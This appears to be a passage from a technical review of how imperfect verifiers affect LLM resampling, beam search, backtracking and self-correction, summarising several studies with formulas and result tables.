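Many verifiers return a score, and the system accepts answers above a cut-off. Raising the cut-off usually increases precision but requires more draws. Dorner and colleagues prove that results at a small budget are almost useless for predicting results at a large one. At a low cut-off, accuracy depends only on whether the verifier can recognise the worst answers. At a high cut-off, it depends on the few answers with the highest scores, and it stops rising if some of those are wrong. For any results up to a given budget, one can construct a verifier that fits them and ends at 0% accuracy, and another that fits them and ends at 100%. Even if a stricter cut-off never lowers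 precision, accuracy could still end anywhere from its current level to 100%. In an experiment with a small Qwen model on one grade-school word problem, different verifiers gave similar accuracy at first and then diverged.

Dorner and colleagues also compare resampling with best-of-N, in which the solver writes N answers and the system returns the one with the highest score. Under weak assumptions, resampling is more accurate for the same average number of draws, and both methods approach the same accuracy as that number grows.

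### A limited number of samples

Few systems can go on drawing for ever. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for N sampled answers. It needs three quantities:

- p is the probability that a sampled answer is correct, which is 1−ε if the whole answer counts as one step.
- a = p(1−α) is the probability that a sample is correct and the verifier accepts it.
- s = a + (1−p)δ is the probability that the verifier accepts a sample, right or wrong.

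The system submits one accepted answer at random and fails if there are none. Its probability of success is

$$S_N=\frac{a}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^N\right).$$

The verifier rejects all N samples with probability (1−s)^N, so the bracket is the chance that it accepts at least one. As N grows, the bracket approaches 1 and success approaches the precision, a/s, which Iyengar calls the precision ceiling. Choosing at random among the accepted answers is equivalent to taking the first one, so the formula also describes a system that draws answers one at a time and stops when one is accepted or after N draws.

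Take a solver that is right 30% of the time and a verifier that accepts 10% of wrong answers:

| Samples N | At least one correct | Success, α = 20% | Success, α = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | 24.0% | 15.0% |
| 2 | 51.0% | 40.6% | 26.7% |
| 4 | 76.0% | 59.9% | 42.9% |
| 16 | 99.7% | 77.2% | 66.9% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 77.4% | 68.2% |

Raising the false rejection rate α from 20% to 50% lowers accuracy by 17 points with four samples and by 9 points with unlimited samples. False rejections do more harm at small budgets because they leave fewer correct candidates. At an α of 50%, only 15 samples in 100 are both correct and accepted, and the system would need nine samples to match the accuracy it reaches with four at an α of 20%.

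Coverage is the chance that at least one of N samples is correct. Replacing p with a gives the thinned coverage, 1−(1−a)^N, which is the success rate of a verifier that makes the same false rejections but never accepts a wrong answer. Iyengar proves that actual success is at most Nδ below thinned coverage. With four samples and an α of 50%, thinned coverage is 47.8%. False rejections therefore account for 28 of the 33 percentage points between coverage and success, and wrong acceptances for the other 5. As N rises, wrong acceptances account for more of the gap, until they account for all of it.

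With a single sample, a filter can only remove answers. Iyengar shows this on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues for an agent to fix. One attempt resolved 32.5% of the issues. When the system submitted only patches that a language model judge scored at least 0.5, it resolved 25.1%, so the judge must have rejected about 23% of the correct patches.

The harm from a cap on attempts depends on what the system does when it reaches the cap. If it keeps the last attempt, as in the experiments of Lu and colleagues, success is an average of the precision and the solver's own accuracy. The verifier then helps whenever 1−α > δ, even with a cap of two. In the example with four samples and an α of 50%, keeping the last attempt raises success from 42.9% to 50.1%. Abstaining may still be better where a wrong answer does more harm than no answer.

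### How well does the formula predict real systems?

Iyengar used public data from seven benchmarks in mathematics, science questions, programming and software engineering. The data covered 26 models, 175 software agents and six kinds of real verifier, including unit tests, which are short programs that check whether code gives the expected results. The formula applies to one task at a time, because p, α and δ vary between tasks. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, solved problems in the MATH benchmark 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would give 96% coverage. The measured rates give 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

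Iyengar's method, SPLIT, estimates the rates from a small labelled sample and uses the formula to decide which models to use, how many answers to draw and how much to verify within a budget. On tasks outside the sample, it came within 0.02 to 0.8 percentage points of the best choice in hindsight. Every fixed rule tested, such as always using the strongest model, fell at least 2.5 points short in at least one case. On the software issues, SPLIT used no verifier for one attempt, a lenient cut-off for two, and a stricter one for four or more.

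SPLIT is better at choosing between options than at forecasting success rates. With a simulated verifier, its forecasts for up to 8,192 samples were off by 1.9 points on average, compared with 7.6 for a power-law curve fitted to the same data. With real unit tests, its advantage shrank to about half a point, and it did worse than the curve when the system submitted the highest-scoring patch. The formula also assumes that samples for a given task are independent, so N overstates the number of separate attempts when a solver keeps producing near-copies of one answer.

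Once the verifier has accepted an answer, drawing more samples can't raise the chance that a randomly chosen accepted answer is correct. In simulations based on measured rates for competitive programming problems, stopping at the first acceptance achieved about the same success with 5–25% less computation. Using the saved computation on unresolved problems added 0.56 points.

### Wrong acceptances set the ceiling

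In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) tested the precision ceiling on short programming tasks. They used the HumanEval benchmark's ordinary unit tests as the verifier, then checked whether accepted programs were correct with a much larger set of tests. For several weaker models, the share of accepted programs that were correct was below GPT-4o's accuracy on a single attempt, and no number of extra samples could close that gap.

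Wrong programs passed the tests more often when they came from strong models. Iyengar measured δ, the share of wrong programs that pass, at 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, an early open model, and 31% for GPT-4o on the same tests. Accepted programs from strong models were still wrong less often, which is possible because a strong model writes few wrong programs. If there are no false rejections, 96.7% of accepted programs are correct for a solver that is right 90% of the time with a δ of 31%, compared with 88.1% for one that is right 10% of the time with a δ of 1.5%.

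If wrong answers carry a penalty, more sampling can make results worse. Stroebl and colleagues gave each correct program a value of 1, subtracted between 0 and 8 for each wrong one, and counted a failure to submit as 0. Even with free computation, the best number of attempts was often below ten, and for some weak models it was zero. If the penalty for a wrong answer is C times the value of a correct one, submitting has a positive expected value only when precision exceeds C/(1+C), which is 50% for a C of 1 and 80% for a C of 4. Tasks still unresolved after several attempts are mostly hard ones, where p is low and an accepted answer is more likely to be wrong. In that experiment, a falsely rejected program could be worth more than another draw on the same task.

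The gains from drawing more samples often shrink early, even without a penalty. *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust* (Sarkar and Baichoo, 2026) examined 185 collections of scored answers in which the system kept the highest-scoring answer. The median accuracy curve was within about three percentage points of its best value by the tenth sample.

### When the verifier rejects the same method every time

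The precision rule treats each false rejection as a fresh accident, so that a valid step rejected once may pass the next time. A verifier that doesn't recognise a method will reject it on every draw. Suppose that an α of 10% comes entirely from one problem in ten, on which the verifier rejects every valid step, and that it makes no false rejections elsewhere. With ε at 10% and δ at 30%:

| | Step accuracy | Draws per step |
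|---|---|---|
| Nine problems in ten | 96.8% | 1.08 |
| One problem in ten | 0% | 33 |
| Average | 87.1% | 4.3 |

With the same average α, accuracy now falls to 87.1% instead of rising to 96.4%. On the affected problems, the system rejects valid steps until it accepts a wrong one, so unlimited redrawing turns a 90% chance of success into certain failure. A cap on attempts would limit the damage if the system kept the last draw.

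Stroebl and colleagues consider false rejections the lesser problem because a system can draw more samples. They acknowledge that a verifier might reject every correct solution, but say it is unclear whether this happens in practice. Some of the verifier programs that Yin and colleagues tested did reject every solution to their task, so a system using one of them would keep drawing samples until it ran out of attempts.

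If the verifier rejects only one of several valid methods, resampling can still succeed by drawing another. The condition 1−α > δ then applies to each problem separately. With a δ of 30%, resampling helps as long as fewer than 70% of the solver's valid attempts use the rejected method. If 95% of them do, precision on that problem falls to 60%, below the solver's unaided accuracy of 90%.

A low average α is therefore not enough to show that redrawing is safe. A more direct test is to draw several valid solutions to each problem and count the problems for which the verifier rejects all of them.

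### Search that prunes the only valid branch

A search that compares partial solutions can permanently discard a valid one. At each step of beam search, the solver writes several candidates, the verifier ranks them, and only the best few continue. The system never returns to a candidate it has dropped. If the verifier keeps at least one valid branch 95% of the time at each step, a valid branch survives ten steps only about 60% of the time, however many continuations the solver writes from the invalid branches that remain.

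Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared beam search with independently sampled solutions. They used Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B as solvers and trained two kinds of verifier from them. A value model estimates the chance that a partial solution will lead to the right answer, while a process reward model judges whether the latest step is correct. Both methods produced the same number of complete solutions, although the search also wrote eight candidates at each step for every one it kept. The table gives the difference in coverage between search and independent sampling for DeepSeekMath, in percentage points, at three levels of difficulty in the MATH benchmark:

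| Difficulty | Value model, 1 solution | Value model, 32 solutions | Process reward model, 1 solution | Process reward model, 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 5 | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |

Beam search did better than independent sampling when only one solution was produced, but worse when 32 were. Each independent solution is a separate chance to be right. The solutions at the end of a beam search all descend from the branches that the verifier kept, so one bad ranking early on can rule out every valid solution.

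To find the cause, Yu and colleagues took partial solutions from searches guided by the value model and had the solver finish each one several times. They counted a branch as valid if any attempt reached the right answer. In 77–89% of failed searches, the solver produced at least one valid branch at some step, but the verifier kept none. In the rest, the solver failed to produce a valid branch at some step. The verifier most often rejected every valid branch when valid branches were rare, which is also when search would be most useful.

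Two simple changes made the verifier's ranking less decisive. Choosing branches at random, with better odds for higher scores, raised the share of selections that kept a valid branch by 1.6 to 11.8 points. Finishing each partial solution once and relying only on the verifier's score for the result raised it by 1.7 to 6.0 points. These are gains at single selection stages, and Yu and colleagues don't report how much they add to the final success rate.

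The solvers and verifiers are small by current standards, and Yu and colleagues note that larger verifiers might prune less badly. Their measure, coverage, also favours independent sampling because it counts a problem as solved if any solution is right. A system can benefit from this only if it can reliably recognise the right solution, for example with a proof checker.

### Going back more than one step

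Drawing a step again helps only if a valid next step exists. If the verifier has already accepted a wrong step, every continuation starts from a mistake, and the system may redraw indefinitely without finding a valid step. Backtracking lets it erase earlier steps as well.

Botta, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation*, tested this on a small scale. They trained a language model to write strings of balanced brackets, such as "[()]", and collected beginnings that had led it into an error. When the model tried again from the point just before the error, it completed the string correctly 33.1% of the time. Erasing earlier brackets too made a large difference:

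| Extra brackets erased | Correct completions |
|---|---|
| 0 | 33.1% |
| 1 | 36.6% |
| 2 | 43.8% |
| 4 | 59.1% |
| 8 | 79.0% |

All of these beginnings could still have become valid strings, but they were unusual enough that the model had trouble continuing them. Redrawing the next bracket left the beginnings unchanged.

Botta and colleagues then trained a simple verifier to decide when to backtrack. With up to four backtracks of six brackets each, the model completed 92.1% of the difficult strings. On 10,000 new and unusual beginnings, four backtracks of four brackets each reduced errors from 240 to 179, and from 462 to 200 when the model sampled more freely.

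In a second task, CodeLlama, an open programming model from Meta, wrote test cases for a short Python function. The share of requested test cases that were both correct and distinct rose from 66.0% without a verifier to 71.4% with up to four backtracks. A verifier with access to the right answers did only slightly better, at 71.9%. Each false rejection used up one of the limited backtracks. Backtracking only when the verifier gave the text less than a 10% chance of being correct worked better than using a 50% threshold, which yielded 67.6%. Allowing ten backtracks instead of four lowered the result to 69.2%. Botta and colleagues suspect that rewriting sound text gave the model new chances to make mistakes. The differences are small relative to the variation between runs, so the experiment supports that explanation only weakly.

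### What backtracking can guarantee

Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, prove that random backtracking can stop small errors in a verifier's scores from building up. Their goal is to sample correct answers in the same proportions as the solver would produce them. The ideal score for a partial answer is the probability that the solver will finish it correctly. The verifier's actual score may be too high or too low by up to a factor of κ. If κ is 2, a partial answer with a 20% chance of success could score anywhere from 10% to 40%.

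A simple method chooses each step with probability proportional to the solver's own probability times the verifier's score, and never goes back. If the scores are exact, it samples from the intended distribution. Rohatgi and colleagues show how it fails when the scores are inexact, using strings of the letters a, b and c. The solver writes each letter equally often, and a string is correct if it contains no c, so a and b should be equally common among correct strings. If the verifier overrates every partial string ending in a by 10%, the method chooses the letter a 52.4% of the time. Over 1,600 letters it writes about 838 a's instead of 800, nearly two standard deviations too many. The strings are still correct, but their distribution moves further from the intended one as they get longer.

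In their other example, the verifier's score arrives one step late. It gives no help in choosing the current step but shows whether the previous one was good, which is useful only to a method that can go back. Their algorithm, VGB, works as follows:

1. Start with an empty answer.
2. Give each possible next step a weight equal to the solver's probability of writing it times the verifier's score for the answer with that step added.
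3. Give the option of erasing the last step a weight equal to the verifier's score for the current answer.
4. With probability one half, stay put. Otherwise, choose one of these moves at random in proportion to its weight. From a complete answer, the only move is back.
5. After a fixed number of moves, return the answer if it is complete, and start over if it isn't.

The errors cancel because each score affects both how readily the algorithm enters a partial answer and how readily it backtracks from it. If the verifier overrates a partial answer, the algorithm enters it too often but also backtracks from it too readily. In the long run, the time spent at a complete answer depends only on the solver's probability of writing it and on its final score. If the final check is exact, the proportions among complete answers are therefore correct even if the earlier scores were wrong.

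For an answer of T steps, the required number of moves grows roughly as T²κ⁴. Each run ends on a complete answer with probability at least 1/(8κT), so the system may need many runs, and the total work grows as T³. A modified version reduces this to T². Redrawing whole answers can take exponentially longer. A solver with an ε of 10% writes 100 valid steps in a row about once in 37,650 attempts, so it would need many attempts even with a perfect check of the final answer.

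Rohatgi and colleagues also drop the exact final check and require the scores to be accurate only on average over correct answers. VGB is then guaranteed only to give most correct answers a probability not too far below the one they should have, and the bound on the number of moves grows as T⁵.

In experiments, VGB gave a better combination of accuracy and variety on bracket strings than methods that never backtrack. On Python test cases, its distribution of lengths was closer to the target, but the share of distinct outputs was almost the same (37.4% against 37.0%). VGB usually needed more computation. To save time, Rohatgi and colleagues stopped each run at its first complete answer, a shortcut that the theorem doesn't cover.

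The theorem also rules out the most damaging kind of false rejection under resampling, a score of zero for a partial answer that might still succeed. A score within a factor κ of the truth can be too low, but it can't be zero. If the verifier gives a valid step a score of zero, VGB never enters that branch, and backtracking can't recover it. Giving doubtful steps a low score instead of rejecting them keeps the branch open, but the search takes more moves.

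## Which solvers gain from which verifiers?

In experiments, the rates α and δ change with the solver whose answers the verifier checks and with the difficulty of the problems, although the rules so far treat them as fixed properties of a verifier. Lu and colleagues measured this for 37 open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on nine benchmarks that range from school mathematics and Sudoku to common sense and graduate-level science.

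### Verifier gain

Lu and colleagues define verifier gain, which they use to compare solver-verifier pairs, as the verifier's precision minus the solver's accuracy. If a solver is right 60% of the time and 75% of the answers that the verifier accepts are right, the gain is 15 points. The gain is how much accuracy improves if the solver redraws answers until the verifier accepts one, with no limit on the number of draws. A verifier's own accuracy can be a poor guide to its gain. For example, a verifier that accepts every answer from a solver with 90% accuracy is itself right 90% of the time, but its gain is zero.

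The metric is attractive because estimating it takes only a single round of verdicts. To test it, Lu and colleagues took the three smallest models from each of four families and ran all 144 pairings of solver and verifier. They capped the number of attempts and kept the last one if the verifier accepted none. Measured gains were noisy where the predicted gain was small, but the overall trends closely followed the predictions.

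A cap on attempts lowers the gain, but only slightly if the cap is high. If the verifier accepts an attempt with probability s, a system with N attempts should achieve a share 1−(1−s)^(N−1) of the verifier gain. With three attempts, the share is 51% if the verifier accepts 30% of attempts and 84% if it accepts 60%. With nine attempts, the share is at least 94% in both cases, so the acceptance rate matters much less.

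Even without a cap, the metric can overstate the gain. Lu and colleagues calculate precision over a whole benchmark, whereas redrawing works on one problem at a time. Suppose a solver always gets half the problems right and always gets the other half wrong, and the verifier has an α of 10% and a δ of 30%. Of 100 answers, the verifier accepts 45 right ones and 15 wrong ones. Precision is 75% and the verifier gain is 25 points, but redrawing would not change the result on any problem.

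### Checking its own answers

Lu and colleagues had models check their own answers, those of other models in the same family, and those of models from other families. Gains were smallest when a model checked itself, slightly larger within a family, and largest across families. Models that were better at solving problems did not gain more from checking themselves. The Qwen3 and DeepSeek models, the strongest in the study, gained almost nothing from it.

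Larger verifiers made fewer false rejections in all three arrangements. They did not reliably miss fewer errors, and among DeepSeek models checking one another, larger verifiers often missed more. The verifier's skill at solving problems had a similar effect. More skilled verifiers missed more errors in their own work and their family's, but slightly fewer in other families' work.

One proposed cause is that these solvers have already checked their answers. Lu and colleagues searched the outputs for phrases such as "let me verify" and "wait", and found them in 96% of outputs from Qwen3 models and 73% from DeepSeek models, compared with 1–2% from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. If a solver has already caught the errors it can notice, a second check by the same model will find few more. The search is a rough measure, since it counts any output containing the word "mistake" and doesn't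 show whether the model checked anything.

The other proposed cause is that verifiers more readily accept reasoning that resembles their own. Lu and colleagues converted each model's solutions into numerical vectors and measured how similar the vectors were. The more a solver's text resembled the verifier's, the more errors the verifier missed. Across the 108 pairs from different families, gains fell significantly as similarity rose. The gains within families were too small to show a clear trend.

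Training a base model to reason raised average solving accuracy by 8.2% for Qwen2.5 and 35.4% for Qwen3. The trained models made fewer false rejections but missed more of their own errors, so their gain from self-checking fell. Their gain from checking other model families' solutions rose, which widened the gap between the two.

Checking across families could look better in these comparisons even if models had no bias towards their own work. For a strong verifier, the other families consist mostly of weaker solvers, which make more errors, and the next experiments show that these errors are also easier to notice. The families also overlap, because the DeepSeek models in the study are Qwen models that DeepSeek retrained on the outputs of a larger model.

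Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) separate these effects in *Verification Mirage*. They asked six open models that answer questions about medical images to judge wrong answers from all six, without saying which model had written each one, and collected 122,364 verdicts. Their analysis adjusted for how lenient each verifier was in general and how convincing each solver's errors were. The odds that a verifier accepted a wrong answer were still 2.3 to 8.5 times higher if the answer was its own. A verifier that accepts half of other models' wrong answers would then accept 70% to 90% of its own.

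The models also accepted their own right answers more readily, by 5 to 14 percentage points, so self-checking lowers α and raises δ. On average, the preference for their own answers was 7 points stronger when the answers were wrong than when they were right, but estimates of this difference ranged from −7 to +26 points across models.

### Hard problems and strong solvers

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) looked separately at what drives each error rate. They tested GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, each as both solver and verifier, on 4,444 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning. They defined a problem's difficulty by how often the 15 models solved it.

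False rejections became more common as problems got harder, while missed errors showed no consistent trend. This is probably because verifiers often solve the problem themselves and compare answers. In one problem, two people hold bags with the same five coloured balls. One moves a random ball to the other's bag, and the other then moves a random ball back. A small Qwen model correctly found that the bags end up identical with probability 1/3. GPT-4o agreed with its count of two favourable outcomes out of six, but then gave the probability as 1/5 and rejected the answer.

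Solver strength mainly affected how often verifiers missed errors. On mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers written by Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those written by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Its δ therefore rose from 32% to 83%. The comparison used only problems that every solver got wrong at least once, so easier problems can't explain the change. Mistakes in the answer key could explain some of it, since answers marked wrong are more likely to be right when they come from a strong solver.

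Two solutions to the same problem suggest that the difference depended on whether an error contradicted the rest of the solution. The question was whether two people who each choose one of the first six primes get an even sum. Llama-3.1-8B listed the cases correctly but contradicted its list when adding them up, and the verifier caught the error. GPT-4o left out the case where both people choose 2 at the start but reasoned consistently from there, and the same verifier accepted its answer.

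This changes a conclusion from the previous section. When the system redraws rejected answers, a verifier multiplies the odds of error by δ/(1−α), whatever the solver's accuracy. Strong solvers therefore get the same proportional reduction as weak ones only if δ is the same for both, which it isn't here. With an α of 5%, redrawing would cut the odds of error by 66% at a δ of 32%, but by only 13% at a δ of 83%. If the solver revises rejected answers instead, the limit on α is already lower for accurate solvers, and a higher δ lowers it further. For a solver that is right 90% of the time, the same rise in δ lowers the limit from 7.6% to 1.9%.

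In tests by Zhou, Xu and colleagues, solvers of weak to middling strength gained most. With GPT-4o as verifier, the gap between two Google models, Gemma2-9B and Gemma2-27B, shrank from 10.3 to 2.5 percentage points on 181 fairly easy mathematics problems. The problem with benchmark-wide precision doesn't affect these gains, because they were calculated for each problem and then averaged. If the verifier rejected all 64 answers to a problem, the researchers used the solver's unaided accuracy, so a verifier that rejects everything has a gain of zero.

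A stronger verifier helped most on problems of medium difficulty, where the average of its success rates on right and wrong answers rose steadily with its problem-solving ability. On hard mathematics problems, this average levelled off at around 65%. Replacing Qwen2.5-7B with GPT-4o as verifier made little difference on very easy or very hard problems, or when the solver was the strong Qwen2.5-72B. In those cases, neither verifier raised accuracy by more than about 10 points.

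Most of these verifiers wrote only a short explanation before their verdict. Zhou, Xu and colleagues also tested two Qwen3 models that reason at length first. Like the other verifiers, these two models made more false rejections on harder problems and missed more errors from stronger solvers. Unlike the others, they caught more errors on easier problems.

The kind of task matters as well as its difficulty. Lu and colleagues found larger gains on Sudoku, logic puzzles and mathematics than on questions that test knowledge. Someone can check a completed Sudoku without being able to solve one, but checking a fact usually takes the same knowledge as supplying it.

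### Do accurate solvers correct fewer of their errors?

A strong solver could also gain less from a verifier because it is worse at repairing the errors it does make. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* calls this the "accuracy-correction paradox". The evidence is the earlier comparison, in which the DeepSeek model was more accurate than GPT-3.5 but repaired a smaller share of its own errors. The third model, Claude 3 Haiku, repaired 29.1% of its errors, slightly more than GPT-3.5.

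The evidence for the paradox is weak. The DeepSeek model made only 30 errors and repaired five. Repairing eight would have matched GPT-3.5's rate. DeepSeek's 95% confidence interval, 6–35%, contains all of GPT-3.5's, 20–34%. The models are also old. GPT-3.5 Turbo dates from 2023 and Claude 3 Haiku from early 2024. Since the models reviewed only their wrong answers, the experiment didn't measure how many right answers a review would have spoiled.

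Noticing an error and repairing it are separate abilities. When asked whether their wrong solutions were correct, GPT-3.5 recognised 82% of them as wrong and Claude 10%, yet the two models repaired similar shares. Both had lower repair rates when told which step they had themselves identified as faulty. The DeepSeek model repaired eight errors with these hints and five without, although the paper concludes that the hints hurt every model.

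Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested newer models, though none is at today's frontier. Each model reviewed its answers without outside feedback. The table shows results for the short-answer questions in BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, with repairs and losses worked out from the published outcomes:

| Solver | Accuracy before | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers lost | Accuracy after |
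|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 17.0% | 15% | 24% | 25.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28.8% | 14% | 24% | 31.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 35.3% | 22% | 7% | 47.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 38.2% | 24% | 25% | 43.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80.9% | 9% | 0.5% | 82.3% |

Gemini 3 Pro, by far the most accurate, repaired the smallest share of its errors, as the paradox predicts. But the pattern doesn't hold across tasks. On the multiple-choice questions in the same benchmark, it repaired 25% of its errors, the second-highest share of the five models. On logic puzzles that require finding true and false values that satisfy a formula, it repaired all seven of its errors.

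One strong solver was good at repairing errors but gained only 1.1 percentage points on the multiple-choice questions. It lost 3.5% of its right answers, a lower share than any other model, but it had so many right answers that these losses cancelled most of the repairs. A strong solver can therefore gain little even if it repairs errors well.

The opposite happened on a multiple-choice set of expert-level questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 77% of its right answers and repaired only 12% of its wrong ones, yet its accuracy rose from 11% to 13.5% because it had few right answers to lose. Changing so many answers looks more like guessing again than finding mistakes. Stav and colleagues didn't compare a review with a fresh attempt, so some of the repairs may be second tries that happened to be right.

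Gains were more closely related to how easily a model could check its answer than to its starting accuracy on the task. On the logic puzzles, where checking an answer is mechanical, the reviews eliminated about two thirds of errors on average, and no model changed more than 2.1% of its answers from right to wrong. Across 23 kinds of task in BIG-Bench Extra Hard, the average gain had a correlation of 0.65 with ratings of how easily an answer could be checked, but only 0.05 with starting accuracy. The ratings came from two language models, so they are only a rough guide.

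### When missed errors are the larger problem

A verifier's main fault can be accepting wrong answers rather than rejecting correct ones. In the main experiment by Jin and colleagues, the six models checked their own answers on five sets of questions about medical images. They accepted 71.0% of the wrong answers on average. The missed-error rate δ was higher than the false rejection rate α in 27 of the 30 combinations of model and question set. On one set, PMC-VQA, δ was 72.5% and α was 14.8%.

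To check an answer about a medical scan, the verifier often has to find the same detail the solver looked for, so it repeats the solver's mistake. When the models answered again without seeing their original wrong answer, 79.0% of the new answers repeated it or were compatible with it. In a smaller comparison, the missed-error rate was 22 to 34 percentage points lower on everyday images than on medical images.

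Jin and colleagues' remedy, MirageCheck, takes a second look at answers that the verifier has accepted:

1. The model answers the question again without seeing the first answer. If the two differ, it writes a question about a visible detail that would tell them apart.
2. It looks at the image and answers that question without seeing either candidate.
3. It decides which candidate the observation supports, without knowing which came first. The acceptance stands only if the observation supports the original.

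On PMC-VQA, this lowered δ from 72.5% to 40.3% but raised α from 14.8% to 31.4%. The trade would be worthwhile if the system redrew rejected answers, because the verifier would then cut the odds of error by 41% instead of 15%. Each answer takes about nine model calls.

The benefit was small when the solver had to revise its answers. Over five rounds of feedback, average accuracy across all five question sets fell from 41.2% to 38.6% with the ordinary verifier. With MirageCheck it ended at 41.3%, almost the same as for the first answers. A rejection indicates that an answer may be wrong, but the solver still has to find the right one in the same image.

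Missed errors and false rejections also affect accuracy differently. If a solver is right 90% of the time and its verifier has an α of 5% and the δ of 83% that Qwen2.5-72B had on Qwen3-32B's answers, then out of 1,000 answers the verifier misses 83 errors, falsely rejects 45 right answers and correctly rejects 17 wrong ones. The missed errors are more common, but they leave the solver's accuracy unchanged. The false rejections can lower it, and will if the solver spoils more than 17 of the 45 right answers while revising, since it can fix at most 17 wrong ones.

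That comparison assumes that accepting an answer has no consequences of its own. Jin and colleagues treat missed errors as more dangerous than false rejections in medicine, because a verifier's approval could lead someone to act on a wrong diagnosis.

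## Did fine-tuning on curated dialogues make a verifier reject fewer valid steps?

Sun and colleagues fine-tuned their verifier on about 2,800 simulated tutoring dialogues and claim that this minimises α. Accuracy rose in most of their tests, but they did not measure α or δ. A verifier can raise accuracy without rejecting fewer valid steps.

### How the solver and verifier take turns

Both models start as Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, an open model with 8 billion parameters that reads images as well as text. Given a problem with a picture or diagram, they work as follows:

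1. The solver reads the problem, its own earlier steps and the verifier's latest comment, and writes the next step.
2. The verifier reads the problem and all the steps so far. It writes a comment and a score, which is 0 if the latest step contains anything invented, unsupported or incorrect, and 1 otherwise.
3. They repeat this until the verifier accepts a final answer and sends a stop marker.

After a score of 0, the step stays in place and the solver can continue. The verifier also comments on steps it accepts, usually to set the next small goal. It can therefore help or mislead the solver without rejecting anything, which the break-even inequality leaves out.

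Sun and colleagues left the verifier's earlier comments out of its prompt because the verifier might otherwise approve a step just for following them. Variants that kept the comments levelled off at 70% and 71% accuracy, while the standard design peaked at 75%.

### Ten votes per step

The training set, CoRe, consists of simulated conversations between a student and a teacher about mathematics problems with images. GPT-4o judged each of the student's steps ten times, giving 1 for valid and 0 for wrong. Steps with an average of at least 0.7 were labelled valid, those with an average of at most 0.3 were labelled wrong, and the rest received no label.

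Suppose that a step is valid and that GPT-4o's ten judgments are independent. The label then depends on how often GPT-4o approves such a step:

| GPT-4o approves | Labelled valid | Labelled wrong | No label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of the time | 98.7% | 0.0% | 1.3% |
| 60% of the time | 38.2% | 5.5% | 56.3% |
| 10% of the time | 0.0% | 98.7% | 1.3% |

The rule works well when GPT-4o's judgments of a step vary. If it approves valid steps 60% of the time, a single judgment would mislabel 40% of them. With ten votes, only about one in eight of the steps that keep a label is mislabelled, though more than half of the steps are discarded. But voting can't remove an error that GPT-4o makes consistently. If it approves an unusual but sound method only 10% of the time, nearly every step that uses the method is labelled invalid, and the verifier learns to reject it.

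Sun and colleagues then removed dialogues that were longer than 28,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads) or did not end with a properly formatted answer. They also removed any dialogue in which more than 15% of the steps were wrong, so the verifier never trained on a student who was often wrong. This means a dialogue with fewer than seven steps can't contain a wrong one, and a dialogue with seven to thirteen can contain only one.

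The final set has 2,792 dialogues with 24,946 "valid" labels and 1,406 "wrong" ones. These add up to 26,352, eight fewer than the stated total, and 94.7% of them are "valid". At least 1,386 dialogues, about half, contain no wrong step.

The middle band of the label rule also seems to have removed very little. Of the 29,146 student messages in the dialogues, 2,794 have no label, almost exactly one per dialogue. These could be the opening messages, in which case either GPT-4o was rarely undecided or Sun and colleagues discarded the whole dialogue when it was.

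With so few "wrong" labels, a small consistent bias in GPT-4o would matter. If it labeled just 1% of the valid steps "wrong", about 250 of the 1,406 "wrong" labels, or 18%, would be mistakes.

### Accuracy before the solver was trained

Sun and colleagues trained the verifier to reproduce both the teacher's comments and the scores, in three passes through the data. They left the part of the model that processes images unchanged, so the training could affect how the verifier reasoned about a picture but not the visual features it received.

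The cleanest test of this training uses the original solver, before any training of its own. MathVerse consists of mathematics problems with diagrams, each in several versions that move information between the text and the picture. MathVista has separate scores for geometry and algebra, and MMMU covers a wide range of academic subjects. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

| Solver | Verifier | MathVerse | MathVista geometry | MathVista algebra | MMMU |
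|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | None | 46.83 | 67.31 | 64.06 | 62.44 |
| 8B | Untrained | 45.69 | 63.46 | 69.75 | 63.00 |
| 8B | Fine-tuned | 47.23 | 70.67 | 69.40 | 64.22 |
| 4B | None | 43.76 | 62.98 | 61.21 | 60.22 |
| 4B | Untrained | 46.14 | 64.42 | 62.99 | 57.89 |
| 4B | Fine-tuned | 46.98 | 67.79 | 69.40 | 62.78 |

The untrained verifier lowered accuracy in three of the eight cases. The fine-tuned verifier raised accuracy in all eight and did better than the untrained one in seven. This is decent evidence that the training made the verifier more useful.

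The size of the improvement is much less certain. The percentages fit test sets of 208 geometry, 281 algebra and 900 MMMU questions. On geometry, the 8B solver got 7 more answers right with the fine-tuned verifier than with no verifier, and 15 more than with the untrained one. On algebra, it got one fewer right with the fine-tuned verifier than with the untrained one. The paper gives single scores without margins of error and doesn't say how many answers changed in each direction. A net gain of 7 could mean that 7 answers improved and none got worse, but it could also mean that 27 improved and 20 got worse, which could easily happen by chance.

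The comparison with no verifier has another problem, because the solver got different instructions. Alone, it had to write out a complete solution, but with a verifier it had to restate the problem first, take one small step at a time and withhold its final answer until the verifier approved. Sun and colleagues kept the task description and answer format the same so that any difference would come from verification. But working in small steps could change accuracy even if the verifier's comments were useless. A partner that approved every step would have been a good control. The difference in instructions doesn't affect the comparison between the untrained and fine-tuned verifiers, since the solver worked in dialogue with both.

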